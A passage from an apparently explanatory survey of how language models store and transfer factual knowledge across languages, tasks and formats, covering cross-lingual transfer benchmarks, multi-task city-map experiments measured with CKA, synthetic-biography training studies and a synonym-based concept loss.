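Even strong alignment is weak evidence of shared knowledge. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language, and found that a single rotation mapped one model's representations onto another's. The models have no parameters in common, so they cannot be sharing knowledge. Similar texts seem to produce similar structures, whether or not those structures are connected. Gaber and colleagues found the same pattern in their two copies of English, whose token vectors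 had similar overall arrangements although matching tokens did not have matching vectors.

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested the connection by changing alignment and checking whether transfer changed with it. They trained 39 models with 1 billion parameters, varying how much of the vocabulary each language received. A fairer allocation made translations much more alike in the early and middle layers, and it increased the overlap between the internal units that the model used to recall a fact in each language. Yet it did not change how much training on one language helped the model predict text in another. English text improved predictions in French and slightly worsened them in Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokenizer the researchers used.

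Contrastive alignment has a similar record in encoders, which represent text instead of generating it. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work in which gains were inconsistent after researchers accounted for model size and random variation between runs. So when a consistency loss makes two vectors more alike, researchers still need to test whether the model can use what it learned in one form to answer in the other.

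### Facts that do not cross languages in larger models

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built such a test for finished models in *ECLeKTic*. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote questions about them, and translated the questions into the other 11. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, which German websites mention often and others rarely do. The transfer score is the share of translated questions that a model answers correctly, counting only questions it also answers correctly in the original language.

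Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65.0 percent and GPT-4o 67.0 percent. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer was lowest from Portuguese to Japanese (23.5 percent) and highest from German to Indonesian (100 percent), and it was generally much better between languages with the same script. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models knew more facts, but above 14 billion parameters the transfer score rose only slightly.

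The test assumes that a missing Wikipedia article means the model saw little about the subject in that language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls this directly by removing every Persian mention of certain subjects from the data for a model's further training. The model then correctly answered, in Persian, 39.9 percent of the questions about facts it had learned in English, compared with a baseline of 26.0 percent for a model without that knowledge.

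Newer models have improved much more at reasoning across languages than at recalling facts. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They point out that a transfer score can rise simply because a model becomes more reliable in the original language. To correct for this, they asked each question ten times per language and measured how closely the success rate in other languages followed the rate in the original one. A score of 100 means the two rates are equal on average.

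On mathematics problems, the median score rose from 90 for older models to 97 for newer ones, and on academic multiple-choice questions it rose from 75 to 93. Scores on ECLeKTic showed no such improvement. They averaged 79.1 for language pairs that share a script and 61.7 for pairs that don't, while script made almost no difference in mathematics. A model can apparently use the same method of calculation in Hindi and English but fail to recall in Hindi a fact it learned in English.

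In some of these failures, the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62.3 percent without help. The score rose to 70.0 percent when Goldman and colleagues named the language the fact came from, to 75.8 percent when they gave the title of the original article, and to 96.0 percent when they included the article's text in the prompt. Names in the question seem to be a particular obstacle. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) reports that supplying them in the original language helped most when the scripts differed. Training two models to reason about possible spellings also narrowed the gap. Neither remedy would work if the models could not access the fact at all from the other language.

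In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024), Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues tested whether models use the same stored fact in different languages. They edited a model's parameters to change its answer in one language, for example to give a wrong birthplace for Alan Turing, then asked the same question in another. If the model uses the same stored fact in both languages, both answers should change.

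Editing a fact in one language often left the answer in another language unchanged. Across pairs of languages with different scripts, 36 percent of the facts that the multilingual model BLOOM recalled in one language were also recalled in the other, but only 8.4 percent of successful edits carried over. For pairs that share a script, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model did better, with 54.7 percent of facts recalled in both languages and 37.6 percent of edits carried over. Correct answers in two languages can therefore come from separate copies of a fact, just as a model may learn both directions of a fact separately.

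The duplication is also incomplete, so a model may recall a fact in one language but not in another. On average, four models with 7 billion parameters recalled 42.5 percent of the facts in at least one of 13 languages, but only 27.6 percent in their best language and 11.8 percent in a typical one. The last figure is low partly because some of these models had trained mainly on one or two languages. The edits are also an imperfect test, because they change only the middle layers and may alter how a model retrieves a fact in one language without changing a part that both languages use.

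*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) suggests how separate copies arise. In a controlled setting, models formed separate representations of the same facts very early in training, and did so more when the language of a text was easy to detect and helped predict what came next. Howe and Wingate's codes are an extreme case, since a single token identifies the code and rules out every token in the other codes.

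## Training on several tasks about one world

A model can store a fact separately for each language and still predict text well in all of them. Researchers who use multi-task training hope that one shared copy will be easier to learn than several. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a general argument for this hope. It proposes that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. One explanation it offers, the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer possible solutions.

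### Fewer solutions for more tasks

Part of the argument is that a model that does two tasks needs a representation that works for both. If S₁ is the set of representations that work for one task and S₂ is the set that work for the other, the model needs one from the overlap, S₁ ∩ S₂, which can't be larger than either set. For example, a rough representation of where cities are may be enough to give compass directions between them, but calculating distances as well requires a more exact one.

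This doesn't show that the model will use one map for both tasks. A network with a rough map for directions and a separate, exact map for distances is also in the overlap. To rule out such a network, Huh and colleagues need another of their hypotheses, that deep networks favor simple fits to the data and that larger networks do so more strongly. Howe and Wingate's results are a reason for caution, because their models kept largely separate copies of English even though a shared solution had a lower loss.

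Huh and colleagues also point out that next-token prediction on varied text is a form of multi-task training. They don't claim that today's models have fully converged, and their measure of agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1.

The idea that harder goals have fewer solutions is also known as the contravariance principle. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of it for pairs of networks that solve the same hard task with no more units than they need. If a linear transformation plus a constant shift turns one network's final layer into the other's, then the earlier layers match in the same way, and so do individual units. A network with a separate map for each task would probably have more units than it needs, so the theorems would probably not apply to it. The theorems help explain why solutions without extra units resemble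 each other, but they don't show whether training finds such a solution.

### What correct answers reveal about a hidden point

*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a result about what a model must represent to do several tasks well. The result concerns disentangled representations, which encode separate properties, such as longitude and latitude, along perpendicular directions.

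In their setup, a model has to locate a hidden point x\* with D coordinates. It receives a series of noisy measurements of the point, after a fixed function has scrambled them without losing information. It then answers N yes-or-no questions about which side of a line the point is on:

the answer to question i is "yes" if cᵢ · x\* > bᵢ

The vector cᵢ sets the direction of the line and bᵢ sets its position. With more than two coordinates, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

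The theorem assumes that the model gives the exact probability of every answer and that the measurements contain some noise. It also requires at least as many questions as coordinates, with lines that face in enough different directions to cover the whole space. Under these conditions, the model's internal state must contain the best estimate of the point, μ. If the model produces its probabilities with a standard S-shaped function, a linear probe can read μ from that state. When the lines are random and far outnumber the coordinates, the representation is also disentangled.

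The proof works because a correct probability reveals a distance. If each cᵢ has length 1, then after t measurements with noise of size σ,

cᵢ · μ = bᵢ + (σ/√t) × Φ⁻¹(probability of "yes")

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ/√t is 0.1. A probability of 84 percent that the point is east of a north-south line puts the estimate one standard deviation, or 0.1, east of that line. A probability of 97.7 percent that it is north of an east-west line puts the estimate 0.2 north. If the lines cross at the origin, the estimate is (0.1, 0.2), and this determines the right probability for every other line. Without noise, every correct answer would be a plain yes or no and would reveal nothing about distance.

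Vafidis and colleagues tested the theory on recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, and on transformers with GPT-2's design. In one test with two coordinates, they fitted a linear probe to a recurrent network using points from three quarters of the plane, then applied it to the remaining quarter. The probe explained 96 percent of the variance in that quarter, compared with 97 percent when fitted to points from the whole plane. Networks did poorly when there were fewer questions than coordinates, as the theory predicts.

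However, the theorem concerns what information a model's state contains, not how the model is organized. A network that computed each answer by a separate mechanism would also satisfy it, because the point's position follows from the answers taken together, even if the network doesn't use that position as a shared concept.

### A world of 5,075 cities

Park's experiments are closer to language modeling. The world is a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with a random code number that gives no hint of its location. A line of training text looks like this:

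`dist(c_865,c_4879)=769`

The answer is the distance between the two cities in tenths of a degree. The model reads the line one character at a time and has to infer the cities' locations from the answers.

There are seven tasks. The last column of the table describes how the city vectors looked after training on one task alone, when Park plotted them along the few directions in which they varied most.

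| Task | Answer | Arrangement of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance between two cities | Threads |
| Triangle area | Area of the triangle between three cities | Arcs |
| Angle | Angle formed by three cities | Flat sheet |
| Compass | Direction from one city to another | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of a group of others | Diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | Length of the outline around several cities | Often a flat sheet |
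| Crossing | Whether two lines between cities cross | Task not learned |

Park trained small six-layer transformers from scratch on different combinations of these tasks. Every model learned by ordinary next-token prediction, so differences between the combinations come from the data, not the loss.

Models could learn each task except crossing on its own, and linear probes could then recover the cities' coordinates from the model's vectors. A single task is enough because it provides many facts about each city. For instance, a city's location is fixed by its distances to three others that are not in a straight line. But the arrangement of the vectors differed between tasks, and sometimes between two models that had learned the same task from different random starts. In the training runs that Park plotted, the arrangement hardly changed after about the first 15 percent of training, although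 accuracy kept improving.

### Comparing maps from different models

Park compared the models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). CKA compares the relations among cities in one model with the relations among the same cities in another. Comparing the vectors directly with cosine similarity wouldn't work, because two models may encode the same information in different directions.

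The calculation starts by subtracting a model's average city vector from each of its city vectors. It then takes the dot product of every pair of cities and puts the results in a table, K. If L is the same table for a second model, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) × √(Σ Lᵢⱼ²))

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if you rotate all of a model's vectors or multiply them by the same number.

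Suppose one model places Lima, Paris and Tokyo at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. A second model that places them at −10, 0 and 10 has a CKA of 1 with the first. A third that places Paris at −1, Lima at 0 and Tokyo at 1 has a CKA of only 0.25 with the first.

The CKA between models trained on different single tasks, excluding the crossing task, was as low as 0.48. With two tasks per model, the average for every pair of task combinations was above 0.84 in the fifth layer. This held even for models with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and area and another on angle and compass. Across all such models, the average CKA in layers four to six was about 0.85, and about the same with three tasks per model. When Park trained one model on all seven tasks, a plot of its main directions looked like a map of the world.

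The crossing task gives more direct evidence that one task can help with another. When models were trained on crossing alone, their accuracy stayed near chance and the probes found no coordinates. But models learned crossing when they were trained on it alongside any one of the other tasks. Park suggests that the other task supplies a map that the model can then use for crossing.

Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks. All models trained on 42 million lines, so those with more tasks did not train for longer. But each task had its own million distinct lines, so a two-task model saw twice as many distinct lines as a single-task model, each half as often. This difference could explain some of the convergence.

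### What a high CKA means

CKA can overstate similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even unrelated representations score above zero, especially when the vectors are long compared with the number of items. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further. After they corrected for both effects, CKA between vision and language models no longer rose systematically with model size. More capable models still had more nearest neighbors in common, so a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis still held.

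These problems matter less for Park's results. The comparison used vectors of 256 numbers and about 4,500 cities, so chance similarity should be no more than about 0.06. The models were also the same size, and Park compared the same layer in each.

A bigger concern is that multi-task training may raise CKA by strengthening a map that single-task models already have. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, which uses the same kind of city tasks, reports that all the models contain a linear map of the world. Multi-task training makes this map larger until it dominates the vectors, which alone can raise CKA a great deal. Suppose two models have the same map but their other content is unrelated, and the map and the other content contribute equally to the tables K and L. Their CKA is 0.5, and it rises to about 0.84 if the map becomes 1.5 times as large and nothing else changes.

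Similarity between two models also does not show that either one uses a single map for all its tasks. Models trained on separate languages develop similar arrangements even though they share no parameters. In Park's more relevant check on individual models, a city's vector was almost the same whichever task name came before it, which suggests that the tasks share a representation of the city.

The city codes make such sharing easier because each city has the same code in every task. In Howe and Wingate's experiments, every word had a different number in each code. Park's results therefore don't show that extra tasks would merge knowledge about something that appears under several names.

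### Adding a hundred invented cities

The second half of Park's study tests whether the model adds new knowledge to the shared map. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on them. Adding them changed none of the model's answers about existing cities.

In the first experiment, the model learned about Atlantis through one task at a time. The data contained 100,000 lines from that task, each with at least one Atlantis city. Park added 20,000 lines of the original data to prevent forgetting, and 256 lines without Atlantis cities from each task to maintain the model's ability to perform it. Park then tested the model on Atlantis cities in all seven tasks.

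A score of 0 means no improvement over the model before fine-tuning, and a score of 1 means the model did as well on Atlantis as it originally did on ordinary cities. For tasks with numerical answers, the scale is logarithmic. If the error on Atlantis was 1,000 before fine-tuning and the error on ordinary cities was 10, reducing the Atlantis error to 100 gives a score of 0.5.

The tasks differed greatly in how far the new knowledge spread. After learning about Atlantis from angles, the model also improved substantially on the other tasks. After learning from distances, it could use the new cities only for distances, even though each new city appeared in an average of at least 1,000 lines and distances to a few known cities are enough to locate it. As with the reversal curse, the model learned a fact in one form and failed to infer something that followed from it.

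Knowledge tended to spread better between two tasks if models trained on each task alone had a high CKA with each other. Park finds this puzzling, because those were separate models and the fine-tuned model had learned all seven tasks together. The distance task had an especially low CKA with the other tasks, and Park calls such a task divergent.

### When a second task makes things worse

Park next fine-tuned the model on Atlantis lines from two tasks at once, trying all 21 pairs. The simplest expectation is that the model will do as well on each test as it did after training on the more helpful task of the pair. Park calls this the best-teacher model:

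expected score on task i = max(score after task j alone, score after task k alone)

For example, suppose a model that learns about Atlantis from angles scores 0.7 on perimeters, and one that learns from compass directions scores 0.4. A model that learns from both should then score 0.7.

Some pairs fell clearly short of this expectation, and all of them included distance. After training on these pairs, the model did worse than it had after training on the better task alone, even though the combined data included the same number of lines from that task. Adding correct information about distances had therefore made the model worse at using the new cities.

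A linear probe showed a similar difference inside the models. Park trained the probe to find the coordinates of 4,000 original cities, then applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances as when it did not. For instance, the probe placed the new cities fairly well in a model fine-tuned on angles and compass directions, but failed completely in one fine-tuned on distances and perimeters. In the failed case, the new cities had ended up in what Park calls a "disconnected corner" of the representation.

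When Park included Atlantis in the original training data for all seven tasks, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis was not the problem. However, unlike the earlier model, this one was trained on the new cities from the start and on every task. Limited capacity is also unlikely to be the cause, because the distance task caused the same trouble in a model with about four times as many parameters.

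### Sharing a map and sharing what is learned

Park explains these results by distinguishing the forward pass, in which a model computes an answer, from the backward pass, in which training calculates how to change each parameter. A model may use one map for every task in the forward pass. But when it learns something new from one task, the backward pass may mostly change parameters outside that map. The model then can't use what it learned when it does the other tasks.

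A simplified case shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's answer about distance is m + 3h, where m comes from the shared map and h is a number that only the distance task uses. The answer is three times as sensitive to h as to m, so gradient descent changes h three times as much. Each unit of change in h also has three times the effect on the answer, so h accounts for nine tenths of the correction and m for one tenth. Training therefore corrects the distance with little change to the shared map.

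This would explain why distance training doesn't help the other tasks, but not why it spoils the benefit of training on angles. In the simplified case, a second task that depended only on m would eventually correct the map. Park does not identify the mechanism but suggests it may depend on how a particular task interacts with the model's architecture.

CKA can't settle the matter, because it measures how similar two sets of representations are, not how a model will change as it learns. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) makes this distinction mathematically. CKA depends on the covariance between the two sets, while the effect of small parameter changes on a model's predictions depends on the covariance within each set.

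Another possibility is that the seven-task model never had a single map for all its tasks. Its distance answers may have relied partly on separate information that the probes missed, which would fit the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. Researchers could test this by editing a city's position in the model's vectors and checking whether the model's answers change in all seven tasks. Beckmann and colleagues used this kind of edit to show that the taxi model relied on its map.

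Park acknowledges that the link between low CKA and poor generalization is only a correlation. Park did not test whether raising the distance task's CKA would make knowledge spread more easily. The evidence that divergent tasks do harm also comes mainly from distance, the only task that Park identifies as divergent. The models were tiny, and their training data contained only correct answers to geometry problems. Ordinary text seldom covers each fact as thoroughly or in as many ways, although developers can come closer by mixing questions and answers into factual text.

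## The same facts as prose and as questions

Most text states facts in prose, but people usually get them from a model by asking questions. A model with a coherent grasp of a fact should be able to supply it in either form. Calderon and colleagues, whose results on reversed questions appear above, designed their study mainly to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall.

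The researchers gave each model the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact was about to appear. In one example, the text stopped just before the name of the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and the model had to supply "Bobby Paterson". A fact counted as stored if the model could complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the same text. It counted as recalled if the model could answer four questions without the article, two in each direction. They sampled eight answers per question and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct.

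| Model | Stored | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |

The gap between storage and recall looks large partly because the standard for recall is stricter. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as able to recall the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. If it answered each question correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right only 66 percent of the time. Reverse questions also cause many, but not all, of the failures.

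Rewording the questions made no significant difference, so the missing article seems to matter more than the exact wording. The article may also provide clues, such as the names of the other band members. One of the two storage tasks is itself a question, so the study shows that recall depends on context but doesn't show that questions are harder than prose.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages, and it recalled 84.6 percent of those stored facts. For the least visited fifth, it had stored 94.5 percent and recalled 63.3 percent of those. Popular facts probably appear more often in the training data, and in more forms, but the researchers could not tell which of these matters because they did not control that data.

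### One hundred thousand invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) controlled all the training data by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. Each person had a six-sentence biography that stated these facts, and in the basic version the facts always came in the same order. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested the models on questions about the other half, whose facts had appeared only in biographies.

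| Biographies per person | When training included questions | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|---|
| One | Afterward | 9.7% |
| One | From the start | 86.6% |
| Five rewordings, same order | Afterward | 41% |
| Same sentences in five orders | Afterward | 70% |
| Five rewordings, shuffled | Afterward | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorized the biographies almost perfectly. Given the preceding text, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99 percent of the time. It also learned the training questions, but it could rarely answer the same kinds of questions about people those questions didn't cover. A model more than five times as large did no better, even after seeing each biography 1,350 times.

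Training lasted equally long in every version, so a model with five biographies per person was trained on each one about a fifth as often as a model with only one. The improvement therefore came from the variety of the rewritten biographies rather than from more repetition.

When questions were mixed with the biographies from the start, the model first learned the answers to the training questions, which helped it memorize the biographies of the same people. It learned the other biographies only later, and began to answer questions about the people in them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. Questions made up 80 percent of the training text, far more than in ordinary pretraining, and accuracy rose with their share.

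### Where the model attaches a fact

To find out why memorized facts were inaccessible, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the models' vectors. One set of probes used the vector just before each fact in a biography to predict the facts still to come. When each person had one biography, the probes identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time until the word immediately before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. When each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probes identified all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

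In the basic version, the model could produce a person's employer only after the sentences that came between the name and the employer, and a question does not include those sentences. The birth date always came straight after the name, which explains why the model answered 33 percent of the questions about birth dates.

Another set of probes received only a person's name. Their accuracy correlated closely with the models' accuracy in answering questions across versions of the data. This suggests that a model answers a question correctly when the name alone is enough to retrieve the fact.

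If every biography has the same wording and order, a model can predict the employer equally well from the name or from all the text so far, and the next-token loss does not penalize the second, less useful option. Shuffling the sentences removes most reliable cues other than the name, so linking the employer to the name becomes the better way to lower the loss. The objective is still pointwise, but training on the shuffled data favors a form of storage that also works in other contexts.

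Allen-Zhu and Li's model trained with BERT's objective still needed suitable data. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on most other facts, even when trained on varied biographies. They suggest that it learned to predict a hidden word from closely related words nearby, such as "Bellevue" from "WA", instead of from the person's name.

### When questions displace biographies

Howe and Wingate ran a similar experiment and found a drawback to combining the formats. They invented 15,000 people and wrote ten versions of each fact for biographies and ten for questions. They trained 35-million-parameter models on biographies alone, on both formats with a shared vocabulary, or on both formats in separate codes like those they used to duplicate English.

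| Training data | Facts recalled in biographies | Facts recalled in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% | not trained |
| Both formats, separate codes | 51.5% | nearly 100% |
| Both formats, shared vocabulary | 18.8% | nearly 100% |

The biography-only model shows how well the network performs when all its capacity goes to one format. The model with separate codes is the baseline without sharing, since it must learn every fact twice. If a shared vocabulary let the model reuse facts across formats, its score should fall between 51.5 and 83.8 percent. It scored well below that range, so Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats interfered with each other, which they call "destructive capacity competition". They think questions took capacity from biographies because questions are less ambiguous.

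The comparison is not quite even, because separate codes give the model a second set of token vectors, and these make up most of the parameters in a network this narrow. The extra parameters may explain part of the 33-point gap. Separate codes also don't fix incoherence. A model that learned facts in one code could almost never supply them in the other, and combining formats is meant to make this possible.

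### Comparing the two biography studies

Allen-Zhu and Li's models showed no such interference. They trained on a mix that included questions from the start, and still predicted the facts in biographies with more than 99 percent accuracy. Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Howe and Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 15,000 |
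| Parameters | 124 million | 35 million |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | None |
| People with training questions | Half | All |
| Main test | Questions about the other half | Facts in a format used in training |

The last two rows show that the studies measure different things. Howe and Wingate's models saw every fact in both formats, so they could answer the questions without learning anything from the biographies. Their scores measure how well a model retains each format, not whether it can use a fact learned in one format in the other. A model could become worse at completing biographies and still use them to answer questions.

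That doesn't explain why one model kept its biographies and the other did not. Howe and Wingate chose the number of people to strain their model's capacity, but the two models do not differ much in size per person. Excluding token vectors, Allen-Zhu and Li's model has about 850 parameters per person and Howe and Wingate's about 630. Howe and Wingate's biography-only model recalled just 83.8 percent of the facts after seeing each fact about 5,780 times, while Allen-Zhu and Li's model saw each biography only about 110 times in mixed training.

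The learning rate is a more likely explanation, because Howe and Wingate's initial rate was 50 times lower. Their joint model may have been at a stage that Allen-Zhu and Li also observed, in which a model has learned the questions but not yet most of the biographies. In that case the 18.8 percent would be due more to slow learning than to a lack of capacity. Neither study tested this directly, and Howe and Wingate tried only one model size for this experiment.

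Model size and the mix of data could still matter. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that when synthetic biographies are mixed with other text, how much a model learns from them can change abruptly as the model grows or as the biographies' share of the data rises. Two similar experiments could therefore get different results if they fall on opposite sides of such a threshold. On present evidence, combining formats risks interference in small models under some training settings, but does not generally cause it.

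### Mixed formats in larger models

Mixing also helps when a pretrained model learns new facts. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people and questions about half of them. All the models memorized the biographies, but those that saw both formats together were over 38 percentage points more accurate on questions about the other half than those that saw the biographies first and the questions afterward.

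The researchers trained a probe to read facts from the models' vectors for questions, then tested it on people who appeared in no training questions. In the models trained in two stages, the probe could read many facts from the vectors for biographies but not from the vectors for questions about the same people. In the models trained on both formats together, it usually worked for both.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the gradients. In mixed training, the gradients from a biography and from a question about the same fact pointed in similar directions, so an update that helped with one tended to help with the other. The loss was the sum of the losses on the two formats, with no term that compared them. The similarity measurements are less conclusive than they look, because the researchers took them in a part of the representation space chosen partly to separate successful recall from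 failure. The probe results are better evidence, but they do not prove that aligned gradients caused the improvement.

Rewriting documents has produced smaller gains on real facts. *AFCS* (2026) describes a way to generate new training text around individual facts from source documents. The table gives accuracy on PopQA and SimpleQA, two benchmarks of factual questions, before and after further pretraining on 20 billion tokens.

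| Model size | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | PopQA | 23.1% | 29.8% |
| 7 billion | SimpleQA | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| 32 billion | PopQA | 29.2% | 37.2% |
| 32 billion | SimpleQA | 5.9% | 9.1% |

Some of the improvement may come from the additional training. But two other rewriting methods that used the same number of tokens raised the smaller model's PopQA score only to 25.7 and 26.4 percent, so the rewriting method also matters. These benchmarks don't show which facts the model had already stored, so better scores may reflect new knowledge as well as better access to old knowledge.

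*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) found that accuracy leveled off as researchers added more paraphrases or synthetic questions and answers. When a model generated more varied study material from the documents, accuracy kept rising as the material grew to 4 billion words.

### New people and new formats

Developers cannot rewrite every document, so it matters whether rewording some of them helps a model use facts from the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, to a population with one biography each. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Adding the celebrities raised accuracy on questions about everyone else from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although the training text about those people was the same. Probes showed that the model now linked their facts more directly to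 their names.

The model had learned a way of storing biographical facts that it applied even to people it had read about only once, so it was doing more than memorizing answers in each format. But the benefit depended on the celebrities' biographies being similar to the other group's. Replacing them with Wikipedia articles and books did not help, and the gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in form, for example when only the celebrities' sentences were shuffled.

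In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) tested transfer between formats more broadly, running about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. They taught facts through questions and answers, encyclopedia-style articles, role-play or worked reasoning, then tested the models in several formats. Each training format used about the same amount of text per fact.

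Models trained on questions could also fill in blanks in articles, and did so better than models trained on articles. Models trained on articles did poorly on questions. If fine-tuning had given the models one version of each fact, equally accessible in both formats, the training format should have mattered much less.

Models found it even harder to reason with facts from training. In one task, the model had to estimate how many members of parliament a diplomat could realistically meet during a four-year term, and its training had included the fact that one diplomat had met 107. Models often failed at such tasks even when they could state the relevant fact when asked directly. Training on examples of reasoning helped, but accuracy remained fairly low. The researchers kept only tasks that a model solved in all five attempts when the information was in its prompt, so the tasks were not too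 difficult.

Adding formats can therefore make a fact easier to retrieve and teach a model to treat similar facts the same way, without any change to the loss. The evidence does not show that the model learns to connect contexts in general. Even Allen-Zhu and Li's best models were trained on the same six kinds of questions about other people. A stronger experiment would train a model on many facts in several formats, then test it with a format that appeared nowhere in training.

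## Training losses that reward meanings instead of exact words

Rewording a text shows a model several ways to state a fact, but the next-token loss still treats only one word as correct at each position. Some researchers have changed the loss to reward any word with the right meaning. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) gives the example of an advertisement for stickers that "can be placed" anywhere. "Positioned", "attached" and "put" would also fit, but the next-token loss counts only the probability of "placed". Because all the probabilities add up to 1, training on this sentence makes the other three words less likely, just as it does for words that don't fit, such as "eaten".

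This complaint holds for single sentences. Over a large body of text, a model also trains on similar sentences with "positioned", and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often writers choose each word. Next-token training therefore doesn't teach the model that "positioned" is wrong. But the loss doesn't mark the two words as synonyms, so the model has to infer this from their similar contexts.

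### Adding up the probabilities of synonyms

Zhang and colleagues replace the single right word with a set, T\*, which contains the original word and its synonyms in that sentence. The concept loss depends on their combined probability:

concept loss = −log Σ p(t), summed over every word t in T\*

For nouns, verbs and adjectives, the researchers combine it with the usual loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × next-token loss + λ × concept loss

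All other words keep the ordinary next-token loss. Suppose a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.10, "put" 0.15, "attached" 0.20 and "positioned" 0.05, for a total of 0.50. The loss for this word then depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −ln 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 × 0.69 | 1.50 |
| 1 | −ln 0.50 | 0.69 |

A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each token, and the two losses push the score of "positioned" in opposite directions. The next-token loss pushes it down with a gradient of size 0.05, equal to the token's probability. The concept loss pushes it up with a gradient of size 0.05/0.50 − 0.05 = 0.05. For "attached", the upward gradient is 0.20/0.50 − 0.20 = 0.20, so the concept loss most strongly raises the score of the synonym that was already most likely.

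Since the concept loss depends only on the synonyms' total probability, it doesn't require a model to spread that probability among them. A model that gave "placed" a probability of 0.50 and the other three words zero would have the same concept loss.

The concept loss accepts more answers in a given context, but it still scores each context separately, so a model could satisfy it in every context and still define a concept one way and use it another.

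### Synonyms from the model's own predictions

The researchers trained each model on 8,000 passages of up to 256 tokens from one of two collections of web text. They applied the concept loss to single-token nouns, verbs and adjectives, which made up about 24 percent of the text. They used the model's 100 most likely predictions at each word's position as candidate synonyms for that word.

They then narrowed the candidates in two ways. One method kept up to ten candidates that were the same part of speech as the original word and whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with its vector. The other prompted an instruction-tuned version of the same model to choose words that would preserve the meaning. The first method found an average of six to eight synonyms per word. The second usually found fewer, and the smallest Falcon model returned none for about two thirds of the words.

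These methods need no dictionary, but they depend on what the model has already learned. If it confuses two words, it may put them in the same set and then learn to treat them as interchangeable.

### Better similarity scores

Zhang and colleagues further trained nine pretrained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three each from Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 3 families. They compared the concept loss with four baselines: no further training, further next-token training on the same text, training with random words in place of the synonyms, and next-token training on extra copies of the text with synonyms swapped in.

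One test used nine sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The researchers represented each sentence by the average of its final-layer vectors, ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, and scored how well this ranking matched the human one, with 100 meaning a perfect match. With the first method of choosing synonyms and one of the two text collections, the concept loss beat next-token training in all nine models, by 0.5 to 4.3 points.

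The table shows the smallest model in each family, with λ at 1 for both real and random synonyms. The last three columns give the scores after the researchers trained the same models further with a contrastive loss on 50,000 groups of sentences.

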